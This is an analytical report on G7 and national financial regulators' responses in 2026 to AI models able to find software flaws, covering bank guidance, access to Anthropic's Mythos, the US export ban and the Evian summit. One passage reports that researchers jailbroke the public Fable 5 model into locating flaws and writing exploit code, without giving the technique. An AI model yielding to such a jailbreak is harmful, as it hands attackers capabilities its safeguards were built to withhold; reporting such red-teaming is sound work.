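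The exercise is therefore little evidence of how the G7 reacted to Mythos. It was still useful, because officials who have practised with their foreign counterparts know whom to call, which they would also need to know in an AI-assisted attack. But by the summit they apparently had not practised responding to an attack with the features that worried them about Mythos, such as many unknown flaws coming to light at once and too little time to repair them.

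### The national cybersecurity agencies

The Cyber Expert Group specialises in banking. A separate body, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, deals with software flaws in general. It brings together agencies such as CISA in the United States, the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain and ANSSI in France. Italy proposed it during its 2024 presidency, according to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*, and it first met in Rome that May. Its work covers the whole economy, from telephone networks to household devices connected to the internet. ANSSI took over the chair in January 2026.

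The agencies met in Paris on 27 May, eight days after the finance ministers issued their communiqué. Their declaration is dated the same day, but ANSSI published it on 8 June, a week before the Evian summit. In it, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) came closer to addressing the problem of Mythos than the financial experts had in 2025. The agencies wrote that criminals and hostile states were already turning AI into a weapon and that attacks would become more automated. They named "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery" as a reason to make software more secure and called for "smart, efficient patching to target the most critical vulnerabilities".

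This advice is sensible and fits what Katayama had been saying about deciding which flaws to fix first. But the agencies did not explain in the declaration how an organisation should choose among hundreds of flaws, how fast it should act, or who should help a small bank that depends on old software. They also did not mention Mythos, access to restricted models, banks, or the finance ministers' pledge. AI was one of four priorities, alongside quantum-safe encryption, telecommunications and the security of small businesses. The agencies planned to meet again in the autumn, so any further work from the full group would come after Evian.

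The declaration's section on small businesses may matter as much to banks as its section on AI. The agencies argued that the parties best able to deal with a risk should be expected to do so, and that technology vendors should make their products secure before selling them. Like any other small business, a small bank cannot rewrite the operating system it buys, however good its security team is.

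On 12 May the working group had also published a list of minimum elements for a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of the components in an AI system. If a bank bought a fraud-detection system, the bill of materials would show the underlying model's maker and version, the data and software libraries that went into the system, and how information moves between its parts. It would also include a digital fingerprint of the model, so the bank could check that nobody had altered the file. If someone later discovered a flaw in one of the libraries, the bank could look up which of its systems use that library instead of asking every supplier.

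The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) arranged the elements in seven categories, covering the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, data, infrastructure, security and performance. It wrote that the elements "are not mandatory" and that it expected to revise them as the technology changed. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the group also considered an entry for how independently an AI system can act, but left it out because countries may handle this differently, for instance in their own safety requirements.

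The experts did the work between August 2025 and February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, so the list was not a response to the model, although the timing makes it look like one. The list helps an organisation find flaws in the AI systems it uses, while the danger from Mythos is that it finds flaws in software of every kind, including payment systems that contain no AI. For those systems, a bank needs an ordinary software bill of materials, and the G7 experts wrote that the new list adds to the ordinary one and does not replace it.

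## What did G7 countries do on their own to protect their banks?

Between April and the end of June 2026, national authorities mostly advised banks. But they license and inspect banks, so they could have required what the G7's experts could only recommend. No G7 country appears to have written a new rule for banks about models like Mythos, though several authorities reminded banks that existing rules applied. Japan did the most, and started before the finance ministers met in Paris.

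### Japan's working group and its advice to banks

On 24 April the Financial Services Agency (FSA) hosted a meeting with the heads of Japan's three megabanks (MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank), the Tokyo Stock Exchange and Kazuo Ueda, the governor of the Bank of Japan. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama told reporters afterwards that the cyber risk from AI was "a threat that is already upon us", according to the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She had proposed a working group, which she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing.

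The comparison to Anthropic's project was generous, because the working group gave its members a place to talk but not, as that project does, a model for testing their systems. The megabanks still welcomed the group because they had found that a bank could learn only a limited amount about the threat on its own. When a reporter asked Katayama whether she had a target date, such as the summer or the end of the year, she gave none. She said the group would have to be agile because something beyond Mythos might appear at any time.

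The group first met on 14 May. Kentaro Okasaka of Reuters reported that it had 36 participants and that Mizuho's chief information security officer would chair it. The membership list in the FSA's *Working Group under the "Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures"* (2026) includes associations of regional banks and insurers, and technology firms such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NTT Data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also joined, so companies that sell AI tools helped draw up advice on defending against AI. These companies know the models best, and the advice does not recommend any of their products. The FSA does not disclose the members' discussions, so outsiders can judge the group only by what it produces.

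On 22 May, eight days after the first meeting, the FSA sent the group's advice to the financial industry in *Request Regarding "Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions"* (2026). The Japanese original shows that an executive director of the Bank of Japan also signed the letter. The letter is guidance, so a bank can decline a request without breaking any rule, although the request comes from its own supervisor.

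The group assumed that banks could not repair every flaw or hire enough people to try. It therefore advised them to prioritize their most important services, especially those that outsiders can reach, such as internet banking. For those systems, a bank should know exactly which software it runs, so that it can tell at once whether a new patch (a software repair) is relevant. It should also close unneeded network connections, delete spare administrator accounts and replace products that their makers no longer support.

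Many Japanese banks pay outside companies to maintain their systems, and the group gave this more attention than most authorities did. It said a bank should check that its contract covers patching at night and on holidays. The bank should also ask whether the supplier would have enough staff if many banks needed help at once, and decide in advance what to leave unrepaired if it wouldn't.

Banks usually rank flaws by a standard severity score from 0 to 10. The group warned that attackers increasingly use flaws with low scores, and advised banks to consider how likely an attack is and how badly it would hurt their own services. If a bank cannot install a fix quickly, it can use a "virtual patch", a filter in front of the system that blocks traffic known to exploit the flaw. The filter protects only against attacks routed through it, and may miss new variants.

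Two of the recommendations carry risks. The group recommended that banks consider testing repairs less thoroughly so they can install them faster, though it acknowledged that this could cause more outages. It also recommended that banks decide when they would shut down an important service themselves to protect it from an attack. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack* had reported on the shutdown option while it was still a draft. In June, Masahiko Kato, who chairs the Japanese Bankers Association, told the public that banks could suspend cash machines to protect customers' assets, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*. Closing cash machines as a precaution may frighten customers, so it is better to warn them before a crisis than during one.

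In a footnote, Japan's Financial Services Agency said it expected institutions to make progress within "approximately one month as a general guideline", or by about 22 June. This was not a firm deadline, but the Paris communiqué gave no date for the G7's work on AI and cyberattacks.

### Did Japanese banks get Mythos?

Some did, for about ten days, but they may have had little time to use it.

Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that officials from the three megabanks met Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and that the American side signalled it would consider giving them access. According to the FSA transcript of Katayama's press conference on 22 May, Bessent told her that the Japanese government and financial sector would have access within about two weeks. Bessent made this bilateral promise a week before the G7 ministers met.

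On 29 May, OpenAI agreed to give certain Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. In Mondo Visione's *Press Conference By KATAYAMA Satsuki, Japan Minister Of Finance* (2026), Katayama said that Japan had not had access to frontier AI until then. She expected other institutions to learn from those with access through the working group and through technology suppliers that serve several banks. These lessons would help a small regional bank only if it shared a supplier or similar software with a large one.

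On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Katayama would not name the institutions, even when a reporter asked about the megabanks, because the contracts were between private companies. In the FSA transcript from that evening, she said that the institutions now had access to the model but that the start of work was "a separate matter".

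Ten days later, the US government's ban on foreign access interrupted the arrangement. According to the FSA's record, Katayama said on 16 June that a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" because Japan was still setting up an environment for testing. That is reasonable, since banks lose little if they have barely used the tool, but it also means that Mythos had probably not yet done much to protect Japanese banks two months after Katayama took up the subject.

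The suspension was still in place on 24 June, when Google offered the megabanks CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws, then writes and installs the repairs. Katayama liked that Google had data centres in Japan, so banks would not have to send their source code abroad, and that its terms ruled out storing customers' data or training on it. According to the FSA transcript, she said OpenAI's model was already in use and Bessent expected Mythos to return soon. By the end of June, Japan's largest banks could turn to two American suppliers while they waited for a third. This was sensible insurance, since Washington had just shown that it could cut off a model overnight, but it does not protect Japan against a decision covering all American models.

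### The British joint statement

The Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on frontier AI on 15 May, three days before the Paris meeting. They wrote that current models are already better at cyberattacks than a skilled practitioner, as well as faster and cheaper. Japan's Financial Services Agency was more careful in its request to banks, citing the British AI Security Institute's caveat that Mythos had not been shown to defeat well-defended systems. The British authorities left that caveat out of their statement.

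They began with governance, saying that directors and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set the firm's strategy and oversee the people who manage them. When making investment decisions, firms should consider the growing danger from old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether their insurance is adequate.

The authorities said firms should be able to sort, rank and fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", using automation where appropriate. They also said firms should control the risks of moving so fast, but did not say how. The Japanese group had at least told banks to weigh the risk of a badly tested fix against the risk of leaving a flaw open.

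The authorities wanted firms to know which outside applications, software libraries and services, including open-source software, are connected to their networks. They also wanted firms to be ready to deal with large numbers of flaws found by others. To make attacks harder, firms should restrict access to their systems and data, and consider AI-enabled defences that can react as fast as an AI-driven attack.

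The advice on recovery is the least detailed. The authorities advise firms to respond to disruption and recover from it quickly, and to read the effective practices that the authorities published in October 2025, half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos.

The statement is guidance, and the authorities wrote in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. But they based it on their rules for operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running), which bind the banks and market infrastructures they regulate. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) therefore treats the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA would interpret the existing rules. A bank could not be punished for ignoring the statement itself, but if it left hundreds of known flaws open, it might find it hard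 to argue that it had not been warned.

The British authorities set no deadline and did not ask banks to report back. They described what a well-prepared bank can do, while the Japanese group told banks what to start on that month. The difference is small for a bank that already has a good security team, but a weaker bank would get more help from the Japanese list. The British authorities also did not promise anyone access to Mythos, although Reuters had reported in April that Anthropic hoped to extend it to British and other European banks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026).

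### The United States and Canada

American banks had less trouble getting the model. Several already had it by mid-May, according to the same Reuters report, and JPMorganChase had been a launch partner.

The US government's best-known measure was the meeting on 7 April, at which Bessent and Jerome Powell warned bank chiefs about Mythos. Bloomberg Government noted that many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Such a meeting doesn't bind banks to do anything, but it can quickly change what they do because their chief executives hear the warning directly from the people who oversee the financial system.

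The federal bank supervisors published little advice. In its spring report on risks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, wrote that banks would cope better with AI-enabled attacks if they patched promptly, required more than a password to log in and used AI tools for defence, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The report creates no duties for banks. The Comptroller, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer had just revised their guidance on how banks should control the risks of the models they use. The revised guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, so it gives little help to a bank that wants to use a model like Mythos to search its own code.

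New York State's financial regulator was more specific in two letters it sent on 21 May, two days after the Paris communiqué, to the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises. It recommended that they fix vulnerabilities faster, map their dependence on suppliers, have people check code written by AI and report incidents promptly, according to Today's General Counsel's *NY Financial Regulator Issues New Cyber Threat Guidance on AI Risks*. It also made recommendations on backups and plans for keeping the business running. The regulator states in both letters that they are not new rules, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), and firms may decide which practices suit them. Today's General Counsel nevertheless advised companies to treat the letters as a sign of what the regulator will enforce.

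In Canada, the central bank and the major lenders also met about Mythos in April. The Bank of Canada chairs a standing group for such problems that includes the finance ministry, regulators, the national cybersecurity agency and experts from the big banks, according to Wealth Professional's *Canadian regulators weigh 'whole of government' fix for mythos AI risk*. The banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), said at the time that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines and would share information about threats instead, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026).

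OSFI did more in private, warning the institutions it regulates in an April email that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Reuters later obtained a redacted copy of the email, and GDN Online carried the report. OSFI attached a bulletin of sound practices that it said were based on existing guidance. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, apparently the public version of the bulletin, recommends good basic security, closer control of suppliers and more automation. The bulletin is guidance for federally regulated banks and insurers and has no legal force of its own.

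The Canadian government says it has access to Mythos, but no Canadian bank would tell reporters whether it also has access, according to The Next Web's *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*.

In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned organisations of every kind, not just banks, that they had only months to prepare for the new models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *'Five Eyes' nations warn AI cybersecurity threats only months out* (2026).

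### The euro area

France, Germany and Italy share a supervisor for their largest banks, the European Central Bank (ECB). On 13 May Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, said that euro area banks had no access to Mythos. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," he told the ECB's newsletter, in an interview quoted in Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). He argued that the lack of access made preparation more urgent. He was right that a bank can replace unsupported software and install overdue patches without Mythos, though it needs something like Mythos to find flaws that nobody has reported.

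In the week of 25 May, the ECB called in the banks it supervises to discuss the risk, according to *AI & Banks* (2026) by the French technology site ActuIA. *AI & Banks* also described talks between the European Union and Anthropic as stalled. Katayama said in June that Europe "still appears to be hesitating in various ways". This criticism was a little unfair, because European supervisors could not give banks access to a model that an American company controlled.

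In a reply to a member of the European Parliament on 25 June, the ECB (2026) said that advanced models could make it quicker and cheaper to exploit flaws in banks' systems, and that it had collected information on how banks use AI. It described work in progress and announced no new duty. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, issued a formal warning on frontier AI dated the same day. The board's warnings cannot compel banks to act. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the European Union's banking, insurance and markets authorities backed the warning and said they were working with national supervisors on clearer expectations.

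The firmest European measure came on 7 July, when the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro area banks and asked for action plans by 31 October. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explained that the ECB could rely on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a binding EU law on technology risk in finance. A letter under that law is harder to ignore than a G7 best practice because the bank has to send its supervisor a response.

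There is little public record of separate action by national supervisors in the euro area. The law firm A&O Shearman wrote in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats* that BaFin, the German supervisor, had significantly increased its focus on cybersecurity by May. The French and Italian supervisors apparently published no comparable measure on frontier AI before July.

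### Deadlines, results and the Paris pledge

| Measure | Type | Whom it binds | Result | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: working group, from 14 May | Meetings | Nobody | Advice to banks | None |
| Japan: request, 22 May | Guidance | Nobody; addressed to firms the FSA supervises | Nine short-term measures | About one month |
| Japan: AI tools, 29 May to 24 June | Access | Only the companies that sign the contracts | GPT-5.5-Cyber, Mythos and CodeMender | About two weeks promised for Mythos; took three |
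| UK: joint statement, 15 May | Guidance | Nobody; existing rules bind regulated firms | None requested | None |
| US: meeting with bank chiefs, 7 April | Meeting | Nobody | None announced | None |
| New York: two letters, 21 May | Guidance | Nobody; addressed to firms the state regulates | None requested | None |
| Canada: OSFI email and bulletin, April | Guidance | Nobody; addressed to federally regulated firms | None requested | None |
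| Euro area: ECB meetings with banks, late May | Meetings | Nobody | None announced | None |
| EU: Systemic Risk Board warning, 25 June | Warning | Nobody | None requested | None |
| Euro area: ECB letter, 7 July | Supervisory letter | Large banks, through existing EU law | Action plans | 31 October |

None of these authorities presented its measure as carrying out the Paris pledge. Several could not have, because Bessent and Powell's meeting with bank chiefs, OSFI's email, the British statement and the first meeting of Japan's working group all came before the communiqué. The British statement does not mention the G7. The ECB's July *Letter on AI enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) names the G7 as one of several forums in which the ECB promotes international coordination, but does not cite anything the ministers agreed there.

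Katayama came closest to connecting Japan's measures to the G7. When she announced the request to banks on 22 May, three days after raising the subject again in Paris, she said she had reported on the matter to the prime minister "based on discussions held at the G7 and in other meetings". But the request does not mention the G7. The FSA linked it to Project YATA-Shield, a cybersecurity package the Japanese government announced on 18 May. The working group had also held its first meeting before Katayama left for Paris.

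The G7 may also have taken ideas from Japan. In the interview that Jiji Press published on 2 July, Katayama said that the G7 would discuss criteria for deciding which flaws to repair first. Six weeks earlier, the FSA had asked Japanese banks to start making those decisions.

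## How did the US block on Anthropic's models reach the summit?

On 12 June, the Friday before the Evian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. In Paris, Satsuki Katayama had asked for like-minded countries to get access to frontier models. Four weeks later, access had become a dispute between the United States and its allies. At Evian, diplomats discussed letting "trusted partners" use the models, and the leaders had lunch with the heads of the AI companies, but they did not agree on a scheme for access. The US government lifted the ban on 30 June after negotiating with Anthropic, but reserved the right to reimpose it.

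### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for use in defence.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, stopped this with a letter. He ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The suspension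 also affected the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using the newest Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

The trouble started when Amazon researchers found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's account that Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. But in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

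In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. These results come from a company that was trying to restore access to its product. If they are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deprive the Chinese military of anything the jailbreak had revealed.

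Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A more powerful jailbreak could have given anyone with a subscription to Fable 5 the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic thought that somebody would probably find one eventually. But according to Anthropic, officials had so far given it only verbal evidence of a single, narrow jailbreak.

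### Export controls on an AI model

Under export controls, a company needs a government licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company confidentially that a particular export now requires a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the ban reached people inside the United States because American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country.

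The United States has restricted exports of AI chips for years, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had used these powers against a particular AI model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security, and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

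Lawyers doubted that these grounds were sufficient. People who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the model itself. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The military intelligence rule is tied to specific countries, but Lutnick applied his order to all foreigners, including users in allied countries such as France.

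Harvard Law Review suggests that the department might argue that access to a model is a slow way of exporting its technology, because of distillation, in which a rival lab asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But under the department's own rules, potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology, so this argument is weak too.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An allied government could therefore lose access to a model because of one department's decision, without the State Department or the Treasury having a formal chance to object.

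### What partners abroad lost

Anthropic had added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that they came from Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, among other countries, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The new partners included power and water companies, hospitals, telecommunications firms and makers of widely used software. They would use Mythos Preview, the version from April, to search their own code for flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the company estimated that a major attack on any one of most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

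It is unclear how much work the order interrupted. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so some had probably not begun. Lutnick's order named only the two new models, and Anthropic said its others were unaffected, so Mythos Preview should have stayed available. But Katayama spoke on 16 June of a suspension in Japan. The European Union won an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

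Foreign defenders also had an alternative. OpenAI was giving its similarly advanced GPT-5.5 to NATO and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a "trusted partner" scheme*. The block therefore probably did little immediate damage to their security.

The political damage was larger. European politicians had long worried that Washington could shut down American technology their countries depended on, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, described the order as confirming that fear. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as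 Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

### The trusted partners talks

The leaders and their delegations arrived in Evian on Monday 15 June. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked to the Americans, mainly Lutnick, about wider access to advanced models. Three diplomatic sources described the talks to Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post published as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The idea was to let selected "trusted partners" use the restricted models to strengthen their defences, particularly against China. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

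That choice would have strongly affected who got access. If a whole country qualified, its government could pass the model on to a central bank or a small hospital. If Washington approved companies one at a time, large firms with American connections would have an advantage, and a supervisor such as the European Central Bank might get no access.

It is unclear who first proposed the scheme. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* credits the allies' representatives, which is plausible because the allies had lost access. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick "had talked about the proposal" with European diplomats, but either side could have started that conversation.

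The White House responded that it had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to addressing its security concerns about Anthropic's model. It neither accepted nor rejected the idea. Rose, Rinke and colleagues (2026) report in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* that by Tuesday a source was telling reporters not to expect a statement on the scheme the next day.

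### The lunch of 17 June

On the last day of the summit, the leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with about a dozen technology executives. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as the head of at least one AI company from each of the other G7 countries. Trump brought Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who represents the US among the G7 finance ministers.

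Many of them cared about the lunch because of the ban, but they seem to have avoided discussing it directly. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral AI, said that nobody had addressed it "head-on", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France said he had made a forceful plea to Trump not to keep the best AI for Americans. Macron may have made the plea outside the lunch, or put it less bluntly there than he did when speaking to reporters.

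At his closing press conference, Macron said it was "a good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of these models, but that their reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. He expected progress on access in the coming weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case that progress did not come.

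Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and asked for access, saying it would benefit both sides. "Our financial systems are interconnected," she said at the lunch. Of the leaders' reported remarks, this came closest to the finance ministers' concern about attacks on banks.

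Trump called the meeting excellent and said AI was "both great and could be bad", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). He did not promise the allies anything in public. He told reporters that his negotiations with Anthropic were "going fine" (Holland, *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are 'going fine'*, 2026). Two days later, he told Axios that he did not consider the company a threat to national security.

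The executives mostly talked about rules. Altman urged governments not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" and proposed an international forum to set standards for testing models. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition, and Carney agreed that the United States could lead one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said common standards could help other countries keep using frontier models. Mensch was wary because a country that writes and enforces the standards can entrench its own companies abroad.

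DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported that the leaders issued no joint declaration on access. Their statement on growth, published the same day, deals with AI and financial stability. Macron said that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards in the coming months, and ministers were to work on it in September.

### Should allies have had access?

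The dispute at Evian was about who should decide which defenders to trust with Mythos 5, and whether nationality was a sensible test. Nobody there is known to have argued that the model should be open to everyone. Anthropic had restricted it from the start, and Macron wanted to keep such models away from authoritarian governments.

The argument for a strict limit is serious. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Each new user adds an account that a spy could steal, and American officials can check on a power company in Ohio more easily than on one overseas. They also cannot undo an attack. A government with doubts could reasonably suspend access for a few days while it investigates.

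But the order was a poor fit for the danger. Amazon's researchers had got around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work. The order barred a German engineer at a US hospital from using any model Anthropic restored, but not an American criminal. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

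Chatham House argued that such controls do not fully prevent dangerous technology from spreading, and that shutting out allied governments and their AI safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do. Anthropic had estimated on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. A ban might delay attackers until then, but the delay is useful only if defenders use it to repair their software, and foreign defenders had less chance to do so under this order.

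The case for access also has a weakness, because Anthropic itself said organisations were already finding flaws faster than they could check and repair them. A bank with hundreds of unrepaired flaws would not have been much safer if it had spent those weeks finding more. The better argument for access is about the long term, because a bank is unlikely to build its security around a tool it can lose on a Friday evening, and its supervisor cannot recommend doing so.

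### How the models came back

Lutnick began to loosen the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, he allowed about 100 American organisations, listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Critics called the selection unfair and opaque, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

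| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| 26 June | Still suspended | About 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | US organisations; Anthropic still negotiating access for foreign partners |

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Thomas and colleagues reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

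Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests, so the settlement left ordinary programmers with more refusals. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power for testing them.

On 1 July, anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington on when foreign partners could get access to Mythos 5. That day Regnier said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about access to Mythos, and that it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

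The trusted partners scheme still had no settled form by then. On 15 July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still called it a "reported initiative". The accounts from those weeks mention no agreed text, list of partners or criteria for choosing them. Allies were seeking access through Anthropic's own programme, as they had before the ban, while the Commerce Department kept the power to stop it.

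### The executive order of 2 June

The phrase "trusted partners" was in American policy before diplomats used it at Evian. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together.

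Trump ruled out using this framework to create a compulsory licence. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed one on Anthropic under export control law. This did not formally contradict Trump's assurance, which covers only that section of his order. But a company deciding whether to volunteer now knew that it could face a compulsory licence if it fell out with the government. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and described this as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

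Nothing in the order requires a trusted partner to be American, so the framework could have accommodated an allied scheme, but Trump did not mention allies in the order. Apart from government agencies, the only potential users he named were operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws and made it one of the three departments responsible for the framework. Bessent, who had discussed access with Katayama in May, therefore had a formal role in deciding how companies and the government would choose partners. If they chose a Japanese bank, it could still have to wait up to 30 days while the US government examined the model.

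## What did the leaders adopt at Evian, and how much came from the finance ministers?

On 17 June the G7 leaders adopted one paragraph on frontier AI and finance. They asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing AI, and asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group to share information and identify best practices. They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups. They did not adopt the concrete measures Satsuki Katayama had told reporters to expect. Much of the paragraph, including one sentence copied almost word for word, came from the communiqué the finance ministers had issued four weeks earlier.

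### One paragraph in a statement on growth

The paragraph is in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which is mostly about energy, supply chains and trade imbalances. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement too. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counted 1,299 words in it. The paragraph on AI has about 150, and the last 40 or so are about quantum technologies. In the rest, the leaders made three requests:

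- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, "including in the financial sector". They should do so with supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies, and consider what AI means for productivity and jobs.
- The Cyber Expert Group should, "as appropriate", share more information and identify best practices.
- Cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups" should have more dialogue.

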